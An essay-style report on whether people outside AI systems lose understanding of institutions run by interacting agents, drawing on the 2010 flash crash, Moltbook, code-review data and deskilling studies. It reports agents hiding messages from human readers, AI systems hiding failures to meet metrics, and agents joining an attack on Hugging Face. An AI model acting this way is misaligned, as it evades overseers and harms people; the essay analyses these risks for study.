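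Hillis argues that when a program emerges from repeated variation and selection, nobody gives its parts a purpose as an engineer would, so asking what a particular line is for may make no sense. The shopkeeper's question, "What was it about my shop?", might also have no good answer. If the bank let her resubmit the application with one figure changed, she might still learn that a premium of 3,500 would get her the loan and one of 3,600 would not. But she would be collecting answers one at a time, with no idea whether they also applied to the florist. She would therefore lack an ability that Hills considers part of understanding, which is to carry an explanation over to a similar case.

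Loss of practice could reduce the shopkeeper's understanding even if the bank's records were open, short and in plain English. She used to prepare three years of accounts for the bank and sit with the manager while he read them, so she saw which figures worried him. If a bookkeeping program now makes her applications, she may remember all this for years, but her daughter, who will take over the shop, will never learn it. Understanding can be lost this way even if nobody forgets anything. How much skill people lose when they rely on AI is a separate question, which experiments can help to answer.

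People learn much of what they know about institutions without taking part in them, so the premise that they learn largely by participating is too broad. Most people who have never stood trial still know what a criminal court does from school, the news and films. Taking part matters more for learning things that nobody writes down, such as which official to ring or how late a payment can be before the bank objects. It also teaches people only about the parts they deal with, which is why the loan officer knows so little about flood estimates. Losing practice would therefore damage people's ability to handle those parts more than their rough understanding of what institutions do, at least while schools and newspapers still describe institutions accurately.

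### Why agents might stop writing for people

Today's agents mostly run on large language models, which learn from human writing, and so they usually write to each other in human language. Companies have little reason of their own to keep it that way. Suppose two companies adjust their agents' messages to get as much as possible of

value = gains from successful deals − cost per bit × length of messages.

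This formula doesn't reward messages for being readable by people. The insurer's agent might send the bank's agent this sentence: "The premium is now 4,100, because the river is more likely to flood this street." Its 80 characters take 640 bits at the usual eight bits per character. If both agents have the same list of 128 possible premiums, the insurer's agent can send just the premium's position on the list, which takes seven bits. But this shorter message leaves out the reason for the increase, which the bank's agent doesn't need for its decision but the shopkeeper could have disputed.

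Companies also benefit from readable messages, because their engineers can find faults more easily and their lawyers can defend a decision. If the formula included a term for these benefits, the agents would use plain language as long as the benefits outweighed the extra length. However, the term would cover only the companies' own benefits. The shopkeeper's interest in understanding why she was refused would count only if she could take her business elsewhere or had some legal claim on the companies.

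Reid and colleagues list communication that "drifts beyond human legibility" among the possible failures of systems with many agents. Another is hidden coordination, in which agents conceal messages inside text that looks ordinary. A person reading that text would find it perfectly clear but miss the hidden messages. They also warn that some oversight methods rely on properties of current models that later models may not have. These concerns are a reason to watch for drift, but they don't show how common or rapid it will be.

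Outsiders can still read a short code if they can find out what it means. Pilots and doctors use abbreviations that anyone can look up, and the companies could publish their list of 128 premiums. The problem is more serious when a code emerges from training and nobody writes down what it means. Such codes should develop more easily between agents that train or work together for a long time than between agents that are new to each other, which need a language they already share. Messages between a bank and its regular insurer would therefore probably become unreadable sooner than messages between the bank and the florist's new agent.

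The drift could affect conduct as well as messages. Stephen Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, points out that people need a rule about which side of the road to drive on, but cars with enough computing power could weave around each other using both sides. Many institutions have simple rules, such as the bank's minimum of 1.25 times the repayments, because the people who apply them can't handle complicated ones. An agent that can weigh each case separately doesn't need the bank's rule, and without it the shopkeeper would lose the part of the procedure that is easiest to understand.

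### Who pays for a readable step?

Helping customers understand its decisions costs a bank money, and how much depends on the method. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 loan applications a year, accepts 6,000 and makes 300 on each loan, or 1.8 million in all. Paying an officer 40 to read each application would cost 400,000, more than a fifth of that. Customers would also wait longer, and some would go to a faster rival. Keeping a record in plain sentences might cost 1 per application, or 10,000 in total, about half of one per cent of what the bank makes. On these invented figures, competition would soon lead the bank to drop the officer but would give it little reason to drop the record.

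A rule that applied to every bank in the country would remove the officer's competitive disadvantage at home, but not against foreign lenders. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) expects the same difficulty between countries. He writes that some may slow down, but they will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Whittlestone and Clarke expect commercial pressure to deploy more autonomous systems, and they worry that rivalry between states will lead developers to spend too little on safety. So the premise about competition is strongest where no common authority can set rules for all competitors, and where a readable step requires a person's time.

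Christiano's main argument is that AI favours goals that are easy to measure, because it makes trial and error far more powerful. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. Trial and error won't work if she wants to help Bob decide whether he *should* vote for Alice, because no quick measurement shows whether she has succeeded. In the loan case, the bank can count complaints much more easily than it can find out how many customers understand their refusals. An agent that tries thousands of versions of the refusal letter and keeps those that produce the fewest complaints may settle on one that sounds final and gives no reason for the decision.

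Christiano expects people to notice such problems and choose better measures for a while, until the systems become too complex for unaided human reasoning to correct. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. He says this could happen if developers fail to build AI systems that try to do what people want, and he supports it with reasoning rather than data. The rest of the outsider argument doesn't depend on that failure, because an honest agent that does exactly what the bank wants could still send seven-bit messages.

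### Human scientists after the metahumans

Ted Chiang's *Catching crumbs from the table* (2000), a one-page story in the journal *Nature*, is about outsiders who can no longer keep up with science. It is written as an editorial in a scientific journal that has received no original research for 25 years. Metahumans, who owe their intelligence to a gene therapy, now dominate research. They share their findings by digital neural transfer, which ordinary humans can't use, and the journals print translations that puzzle even the most brilliant humans. Some human scientists have given up. Others decipher the translations, take metahuman devices apart, or observe metahuman laboratories from a distance with instruments that include a portable neutrino detector, another metahuman device they don't understand.

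In the story, humans fall behind because they lack the concepts they would need and can't use the tools of current research. Several of the usual causes are absent. The metahumans are evidently not keeping their results secret, since human scientists have huge numbers of translated papers. The economy is one of abundance, with no sign that the two groups compete, and humans are in no danger of extinction. If this is plausible, insiders might abandon human language simply because they had something better, so the premise about competition isn't strictly necessary.

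Chiang also assumes that an adult who isn't a metahuman can't become one, because the therapy works only on embryos, before the brain begins to develop. But ordinary people can use AI a little or a lot, and can ask it to explain a result again in different words. The metahumans in the story are also far more intelligent than any human. The agents in the loan case don't need to be, since each of them does work that a clerk used to do.

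Human knowledge grows even under these assumptions. In the fictional editorial, experiments confirm one scholar's reading of some ten-year-old metahuman papers, and studying the devices often gives people new insights. But humans' share of all there is to know shrinks, as Hayek said any individual's share would. The blog post *Science as Hermeneutics* (2020), on 4gravitons, calls the situation "oddly familiar" from science today, and Hardwig's 99 physicists would probably recognize it too. The editorial also argues that outsiders may discover things that insiders miss, because the metahumans' advantages tend to make them unaware of human concerns.

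### The entomologist and the ants

Taking part in a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding it. An entomologist has never carried food back to an ant colony's nest, but she understands the colony better than any ant does. She can mark the ants that carry food, remove half of them and see whether others take over. She can then explain how the colony responds to a loss, which the ants can't do even though they take part in the response. If the outsider argument is that people can't understand AI systems because they are outside them, this example refutes it.

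The entomologist has several advantages over the shopkeeper, though. The ants can't refuse her access to the nest. They will behave next summer much as they did this summer, so what she learns stays true for a long time. When she needs a concept that no ant has, such as division of labour, she and her colleagues can develop it over decades. She also studies ants for a living, which gives her a kind of practice that doesn't require taking part in the colony. The shopkeeper has a shop to run, and the bank doesn't have to let her experiment on its agents.

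Most people's knowledge of ant colonies comes from entomologists. If a profession developed to study automated lending, society might understand its banks better than it ever has, and the shopkeeper could read the findings. They would improve her rough understanding of how lending works but wouldn't tell her why her own application failed. The ant colony is therefore better evidence about what a society can understand collectively than about what each outsider can understand.

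The entomologist is also far more intelligent than an ant. If AI systems became much more capable than the people studying them, the comparison would be less reassuring. It might still hold, since people would have instruments and could use AI systems to help. They would then have to decide whether to trust those systems, much as Chiang's scientists have to trust the neutrino detector.

### A civilisation to study like the weather

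Wolfram expects people to live alongside a "civilization of AIs" much as they live alongside nature, because of what he calls computational irreducibility. The only way to find out what some processes will do is to go through every step. Looking inside such a system would show a few of the steps but no simple explanation of why something happened. Wolfram infers that many systems are like this from his broader principle that most systems whose behaviour isn't obviously simple can perform equally sophisticated computations. That principle is a conjecture, and nobody has shown that it applies to banks.

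Irreducible systems still have features that people can predict. Forecasters can predict rain without being able to predict where each molecule of air will be. Wolfram thinks people will find similar regularities in the behaviour of large numbers of AI systems, perhaps more like those in psychology or social science than in physics. He also expects surprises, the AI equivalent of hurricanes. But he notes that living things have evolved with nature for billions of years and acquired senses and habits that suit it, whereas people are starting from scratch with AI. He suggests that making AI predictable may depend less on new science than on how people arrange their lives around it.

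If Wolfram is right, an outsider could have a useful coarse model of AI systems without following any of their exchanges. The shopkeeper might learn that banks lend less in her district after a wet winter, and plan for it. But unlike the weather, AI systems can change in response to what people learn about them. Suppose local shopkeepers discovered that the bank's agent lent more readily on Mondays and all began to apply then. That would change the mix of Monday applications, and the pattern might disappear once the bank retrained the agent on the new data.

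Unlike the weather, AI systems can also distort the evidence people use to study them. Christiano imagines a police force whose automated systems are meant to reduce complaints and make people feel safe. In time, they achieve this partly by hiding failures and discouraging people from complaining. A researcher relying on the force's published figures would be using data the systems had distorted. Wolfram's comparison works best where people can make their own measurements and nobody gains by influencing what they find.

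### If it takes decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously but which they still call normal technologies. They reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. Narayanan's slides on the paper distinguish between inventing a method, making products and spreading those products through society. A jump in what models can do in a laboratory is therefore weak evidence of how soon a bank will reorganise itself around them. According to Aalborg University's summary for students, Narayanan and Kapoor think the effects will unfold over decades and existing institutions are sufficient to keep humans in control.

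Narayanan kept to this timetable in 2026. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, an interview with the magazine Persuasion, he says that AI will take decades to transform an economy because so many things have to go right first, and that people have a lot of collective power to shape the result. In July, in a talk called *What will be left for us to work on?*, he told a machine learning conference in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves. He said this possibility deserves to be taken seriously, but that no single laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. Self-improving AI is a large exception, since some AI companies are openly trying to automate AI research.

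If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the pace, outsiders are in a better position. Researchers would have time to study one generation of lending agents before the next arrived. Legislators could require readable records before companies came to depend on unreadable ones. And if people stay in control, some of them will have to understand the agents well enough to supervise them, so the shopkeeper will have someone to ask.

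Even a slow transition wouldn't preserve what people learn by practice. Over 30 years, most shopkeepers who had dealt with a bank manager in person would retire, and their successors might never have met one. Electricity is only partly reassuring as a precedent. It spread gradually and under human control, but Weber's streetcar passengers still didn't know how it moved them. Unlike a passenger, a borrower may need to show that her bank has made a mistake. Narayanan ended his talk in Seoul with his hope for the future of work, human and AI "co-superintelligence", which offers more to people who work closely with AI than to those who stay away from it.

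### Where the argument holds

The outsider argument is not true of everyone outside AI systems, since people can study systems they don't belong to. It can be true of people who neither take part in a system nor study it, but each mechanism by which they might lose understanding depends on its own conditions.

| Mechanism | Has little effect if | Has a large effect if |
|---|---|---|
| No access to records | The law or a contract opens them | Owners can keep them closed, or nobody keeps readable ones |
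| Too much speed or volume | The system changes slowly, and people can search its records or study a sample | The system changes faster than people can study it |
| Concepts that no longer fit | Agents have to give reasons in human terms that match what they do, or outsiders can test them with altered cases | Training produces categories that nobody has translated, and outsiders can't run tests |
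| Loss of practice | People still deal with the institution themselves at times, or learn about it in another way | AI handles all their dealings, and nobody teaches what they used to pick up |

The objections are strongest against the worry about volume, because a profession can study samples and averages even when nobody can read every message. They are weaker against the worry about access, which depends on who owns the records. The problem of concepts is the hardest to judge, because agents that learned from human writing have so far shared a language with people, and it isn't clear how long companies will have reasons to preserve that shared language.

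Loss of practice is the mechanism least affected by the objections. It can happen even if companies are honest and adoption is slow, and a flourishing science of AI systems would give practice mainly to the scientists. It also makes the other remedies less effective. If a new law opened the bank's records tomorrow, the shopkeeper could use them well, because she knows what a surplus is and why a lender wants one. Her daughter might read the same records in 20 years and not know what to look for.

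## What has happened where machines already deal mostly with each other?

Few banks let AI agents settle loans by bargaining with an insurer's agents, so nobody can yet check whether shopkeepers lose track of such dealings. But machines already produce much of the activity in share trading and software, and people have had to work out afterwards what happened. Their attempts show how long an explanation takes, what records it needs and whether experts end up agreeing on it.

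### Thirty-six minutes in May

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes, though no news that day could explain it. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost about 1,000 points, most of them in under five minutes.

The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that follows an index of 500 large American companies and trades only electronically. Each contract was then worth about $50,000. The timeline below mostly follows *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), the official report by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulate American futures and share trading.

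| New York time | What happened |
|---|---|
| Morning | Buyers have orders waiting for about 100,000 E-mini contracts |
| 2:32 | A mutual fund company's program starts to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:40 | The waiting buy orders are down to about 15,000 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:45 | The E-mini's price falls by about 5 per cent |
| 2:45:28 | With fewer than 1,050 contracts left on the buying side, the exchange's computers stop E-mini trading for five seconds |
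| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price soon begins to recover |
| Until 3:00 | More than 300 shares and funds trade at absurd prices, in over 20,000 separate trades |
| 3:08 | Most prices are back near their earlier levels |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments, bought many of the contracts at first, then began selling them to each other. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, they traded over 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings.

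The selling program counted all this as volume. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its sales target for the next minute was 900. If traders then passed the same contracts around until the volume reached 50,000, the target rose to 4,500, although no new buyer had arrived. Each program was following its own instructions, and the trouble came from the way they interacted.

As the fall spread to individual shares, Accenture dropped from $39.98 to one cent in three minutes and was back at $39.51 a minute later. The firms that normally buy in a falling market had largely stopped trading. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, a 2010 speech, the SEC adviser Berman reported that these firms told investigators they couldn't tell whether the prices on their screens were real or a data error. They could not trade on erroneous prices, and they did not necessarily want to trade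 if the prices were real. Procter & Gamble was down 23 per cent at one point, and buyers across the whole market put up less than $25 million for its shares before the price fell further.

These firms traded in the market and had some of the best data in the world, yet they could not explain the crash while it was happening. Their confusion made it worse, because they withdrew when they no longer trusted what they saw.

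### Five months to explain it

The regulators published a preliminary report after 12 days. It was 151 pages long and used data about more than 19 billion traded shares, but Euromoney's *CFTC and SEC review the flash crash* (2010) described it as "not very illuminating". Berman himself said it contained no real explanations.

How long regulators then took to assemble the trading data depended on how the records were kept. The E-mini trades on a single exchange, so the CFTC had its data within weeks. Shares trade on many exchanges, each with its own formats and databases, and a dedicated SEC team needed three months to combine the data. Even then, the SEC mostly analyzed trading minute by minute, because people who knew the systems had warned that nobody could reconstruct events to the millisecond.

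The records also did not show the traders' reasons, so more than 20 SEC staff held interviews lasting several hours each, sometimes three or four in a day. They heard that firms had pulled out of the market because prices were moving too fast to trust, which became a central part of the explanation. The staff had expected to hear about conflicting rules at different exchanges. The final report appeared on 30 September, 147 days after the crash.

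In a June survey, over 80 per cent of American retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as the main contributors to the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010), in *The Flash Crash*, tested the claim about high-frequency trading with records that identified the account behind each trade. They concluded that high-frequency traders had not caused the crash but had made it worse, by taking the last contracts at each price before slower traders could. The advisers' rough explanation was therefore partly right, though it overstated the role of high-frequency trading.

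That paper and the official report agree, but they are not independent, because the report's account of what triggered the crash drew partly on an early version of the paper. Independent checking soon became harder. Kirilenko and colleagues write that the CFTC shut off academic access to the data after they published their first results, and that this kept them from measuring a cost their argument relies on.

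### The trader in London

Another suspect emerged almost five years after the crash, when CFTC (2015) announced spoofing charges against Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from London. A spoofer places orders he intends to cancel, so that other traders see supply or demand that isn't there. Sarao's program kept several very large sell orders a few steps above the market price and moved them whenever the price moved.

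In November 2016 Sarao pleaded guilty in a criminal case and admitted the regulator's allegations in a separate civil case. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program's orders on the day of the crash made up 20 to 29 per cent of all sell orders in the E-mini market. The program cancelled them at 2:40 New York time, just before the steepest part of the fall. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after he helped the government identify other cheats.

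Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), in *The Flash Crash*, think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash. They went through every visible order, millisecond by millisecond, and found that sell orders as far from the current price as his had little or no relation to later price movements. They think the nervous market and the fund company's sale are enough to explain the crash. But they could not rule out that some trading programs were monitoring the market for exactly the kind of imbalance he created.

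They also found a clue that earlier studies had missed. Reports of trades in a large share fund began to arrive later and later just as the crash started. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the system began to label the reports as late, and prices started to recover almost immediately. The researchers could not say whether the delay had frightened traders away or the rush of trading had caused the delay.

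Sarao's confession doesn't resolve the disagreement. He admitted contributing to the imbalance between sell and buy orders, but that doesn't establish whether the market would have crashed without him. Aldrich and colleagues point out that nobody can rerun the afternoon without his orders, because analysts don't have the trading programs that were active that day and can't reproduce what the human traders did. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* (2016) found no agreed cause almost six years after the crash. Experts largely agree about the order of events but still disagree about which of them mattered.

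Finding Sarao took so long partly because access to trading data was limited. *Lessons From the "Flash Crash" Regulatory Fiasco*, an opinion article in HuffPost, argues that outside researchers had identified the relevant mechanism years earlier but could not look for the people behind it because they had no access to the data field showing who generated each order.

### A record of every order

Three weeks after the crash, the SEC proposed a single database of share orders, the Consolidated Audit Trail, so that investigators would not have to piece the records together again. Berman said that with such a system he could have given his speech a few months earlier. He also expected that building it would help firms understand their own systems better, as he had seen happen when banks introduced risk management software.

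The SEC approved the detailed plan only in 2016. According to Mondaq's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, the system was then expected to cost $55.8 million a year to run, but by 2025 it cost over $248 million, mainly because trading and message traffic had grown so much. To save money, the SEC (2026) allowed the exchanges to delete all data more than three years old. It has also permanently stopped the collection of information that personally identifies customers. In November 2026, the SEC proposed to take direct control of the system. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* reports that the agency still considers the audit trail necessary but found it hard to administer when 29 organisations owned it.

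The audit trail would have shortened the three months spent on share data. It would have done less for the rest of the inquiry, because it doesn't cover futures such as the E-mini, and order data doesn't show why a firm stopped trading. Because of the three-year limit, the relevant orders might be gone if a share trader came under suspicion as late as Sarao did.

### Price jumps too fast to see

The 2010 crash was slow enough for people to watch. Neil Johnson and colleagues (2013), in *Abrupt Rise of New Machine Ecology Beyond Human Response Time*, searched American share prices from 2006 to 2011 for much faster crashes and spikes. They defined a crash as a fall of more than 0.8 per cent within 1.5 seconds, in which the price ticked down at least ten times without ticking up, and a spike as the same movement upwards. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes. For comparison, they note that a chess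 grandmaster needs about 0.65 seconds just to realise that she is in trouble.

Johnson and colleagues attributed the pattern to many programs crowding into a few strategies at speeds where people cannot intervene. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon (2012), in *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes*, had proposed a more ordinary cause, a special type of order that American rules allow. It lets a trader sweep through the prices on one exchange without that exchange first checking for better prices elsewhere, and a large one can briefly empty the market. If Golub and colleagues are right, people can understand a typical event well enough to change the rule behind it. But no regulator will hold interviews about each of the 18,520 events, so someone who lost money in one of them will probably never learn what caused it.

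### A forum and a market for AI agents

Agents built on language models exchange sentences, which should make them easier to follow than the trading programs of 2010, which mostly exchanged orders and prices. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were meant to post and people were meant just to read. Some posts seemed to show agents founding religions or turning against humanity, and they quickly became news around the world.

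Anyone could read the posts, and most were in plain English, but readers could not tell who had written them. The security company Wiz found an exposed database that listed about 17,000 human owners for some 1.5 million registered agents, and reported that the site could not check whether an "agent" was an AI. In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li used the timing of posts to look for human involvement. Agents on the site's most common software check in at regular intervals if left alone, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. Li could not trace any of the famous episodes to a clearly autonomous agent.

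This explanation took weeks rather than months, and it needed only public data and an idea about what to measure. But the evidence is indirect, because a person could tell an agent once to preach a new religion and then leave it to post on schedule, and the timing of its posts would look fully autonomous. To rule this out, an investigator would need the owner's instructions, which the forum doesn't show.

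Researchers have much better access when they build the market themselves. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal et al., 2025) describes a simulated market made at Microsoft, in which agents acting for customers look for businesses and agents acting for the businesses make them offers. The customers' agents strongly tended to accept the first offer they received, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times the advantage of making a better offer. Because the researchers could change one condition and run the market again, they could answer the sort of question that Aldrich and colleagues had to leave open. However, the customers and businesses were invented, and a real market might behave differently.

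Outside a laboratory, investigators depend on whatever the operators recorded. Liu (2026) notes in *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* that how a group of agents organises its work may be invisible unless someone has set up the system to record it. With such a record, he thinks, the agents' routines are unusually easy to see, because each step leaves a trace. In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the company Hugging Face. About six weeks later, the evaluation organisation METR was able to publish an independent account based on the agents' behaviour, their reasoning and the more than 70,000 messages and files they had exchanged.

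### Code that fewer people read

Software companies record every change to their code, with its author and date, and colleagues usually review a change before it goes in. So if people lose track of software, missing records are unlikely to be the reason.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) follows 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked for output to double within a year, with unlimited use of AI tools. Ten months later, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 changes a month, up from 21.2, and the company attributed about 90 per cent of changes to AI. The paper's main estimate is that AI caused an increase of about 46 per cent, but this is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it. The paper also describes the company as close to a best case.

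The total number of changes roughly tripled, but the number of reviewers grew by only half.

| Share of changes with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. But changes labelled as AI's drew slightly more comments than other changes of the same size by the same developer, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first human review to acceptance.

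The proportion of code changes that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a repair than with a new feature. The researchers treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures would not detect service failures or code that had become hard to maintain.

They would also miss a loss of understanding. Code review catches mistakes, but it is also one of the ways developers learn about code they didn't write. If a fault appears next year, an engineer can still work out what the code does, perhaps with help from an AI system, but she is less likely to find a colleague who already knows. The company has put off some of the work of understanding its code until something goes wrong. That saves effort if few things go wrong, but leaves engineers with a lot to work out if many go wrong at once.

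*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the figures by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people accounted for it. Reviewers also came to leave fewer comments per line on every kind of change, including those with no detectable AI involvement, so AI may be only part of the reason people read less closely.

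Anthropic reports in *When AI Builds Itself* (2026) that its AI system, Claude, wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This figure is self-reported, and it doesn't measure how much of the code an employee had read closely enough to explain.

### When understanding comes back

People later came to understand much of what had happened in these events. How long this took depended more on the records than on the machines' speed. A crash that lasted minutes took weeks to reconstruct when one exchange held the data and months when many did. People couldn't answer the main question about Moltbook from its public archive, because the archive didn't reliably show who was behind each post.

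What-if questions were harder to answer, but AI agents may make them easier in one respect. Nobody could rerun the decisions of the traders of 2010, but Liu points out that agents can easily be copied and reset. If the bank in the loan case kept the exact version of its agent and everything the agent had received, an auditor could rerun the refusal years later with a different premium. To rerun the whole exchange, she would also need the insurer's agent and everything it had received. Liu also warns that agents lose context when they hand work to each other and treat short summaries as authoritative, so even a complete log of their messages may not include the reasons for a decision.

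Trading is extreme in its speed. Few public offices need to act within milliseconds, and a tax assessment that takes a day leaves far more time for someone to notice a mistake. In most other respects, trading and software are easier to investigate than the rest of society. Regulators can demand traders' records, and software companies routinely keep a full history of their code. Mistakes are also easier to undo. The exchanges cancelled the trades made at absurd prices, and a developer can restore yesterday's version of a program. By contrast, when a court orders a bank to reconsider a loan, the shop that applied for it may already have closed.

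The 2010 inquiry also had more than 20 officials, who spent a summer investigating one afternoon of trading because the whole country had seen prices collapse. No agency will do the same for a shopkeeper with one refused loan, even if her case is much simpler. Gradual changes may not prompt an inquiry at all. If the bank's agent approved a slightly smaller share of loan applications from her street each year, no single refusal would look unusual, and an investigator would have to suspect a pattern before knowing which records to request.

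## Do people who rely on AI end up understanding more or less?

The shopkeeper can at least paste the bank's letter into a chatbot and ask what it means. People already use AI this way for public matters. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) sorted 248,935 messages about politics sent to AI systems and found that 64.7 per cent asked for information or an explanation.

If chatbots explain things well, they could restore some of the understanding that outsiders risk losing. But people who let AI do their thinking get less practice at it, so relying on AI might also reduce their understanding.

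Studies of this question measure different things. If a chatbot helps the shopkeeper write a good appeal to the bank, the appeal shows how well she performs with AI. If another lender refuses her next year and she works out on her own that her insurance is to blame, that shows how well she performs once the AI is gone. If she can tell the florist why a higher premium leads to refusals and how small a loan would have to be to get approved, that shows she can explain, which is closest to understanding as Hills and Woodward describe it. A person can do well on one of these measures and badly on the others.

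### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

The best-known evidence that AI erodes skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish clinics began using an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. They used it on some days and not on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before the system arrived with those performed without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients before and 22.4 per cent of 648 patients after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a wide margin of error, from 1.6 to 10.5.

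Something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the study, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. They performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, up from 795. Budzyń and colleagues allowed for patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, and a heavier workload could have reduced that time.

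Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 per cent of patients, down from 28.4 per cent before they had any AI. This difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined more than the AI could make up for, or the patients or the pace of work had changed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of doctors losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. A Norwegian trial reported a different result in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres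 or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse in the last phase than in the first. The trial could have missed a small loss, because three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. The less experienced group also began the last phase about 17 months after the first on average, so what they learned in between could have hidden a decline.

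Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so the loss may fade once people go back to working without AI. Even a temporary loss would matter in a hospital or a bank on the day its AI system fails.

Both studies measured performance without AI, and neither required doctors to explain anything. Spotting a growth on a screen is also very different from understanding an institution. The studies are still relevant because practice with AI may affect what a person can do without it, even after decades of experience.

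### Programmers and pupils

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested something closer to understanding. They gave 52 programmers 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used. Half could ask a chatbot that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on the library's main ideas and on reading and finding errors in code that used it.

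The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. That is about 15 per cent of the available marks, although the paper gives 17 per cent. They were also not significantly faster, partly because some spent up to 11 minutes composing questions. However, all the programmers with AI finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without it ran out of time.

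The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to supervise AI. Programmers without AI had made more mistakes during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them how the library fails.

The screen recordings show that people in the AI group worked in very different ways.

| How they used the chatbot | Programmers | Average time | Average quiz score |
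|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to find or fix errors | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Let it write the code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

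These groups are tiny, and the highest score belongs to two people. The programmers also chose their own methods, so perhaps those who were keener to learn asked more questions and would have scored well anyway. The table does show that people can learn while using AI, and that doing so need not take much longer. Those who asked only about concepts spent two and a half minutes more than those who handed over everything.

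Shen and Tamkin did the work at Anthropic, which sells AI programming tools, so the main result conflicts with their employer's commercial interest. The chatbot was GPT-4o, an older model that answers questions one at a time. Shen and Tamkin expect tools that need fewer instructions to harm learning more, because writing a question makes people think about the task. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years.

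Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment in which high school mathematics pupils were assigned a way of using AI instead of choosing their own. Some had unrestricted access to a tutor based on GPT-4, while others used a version with safeguards, which gave hints designed by teachers instead of answers. According to the summary in *An ODeL-based teacher professional development framework for teacher-facilitated human–AI collaboration*, the unrestricted tutor improved pupils' work during practice but left them doing worse when they later worked alone. The safeguards prevented most of this harm, but that does not show that pupils learned more than they would have without AI. The experiment also did not test whether pupils could explain their methods.

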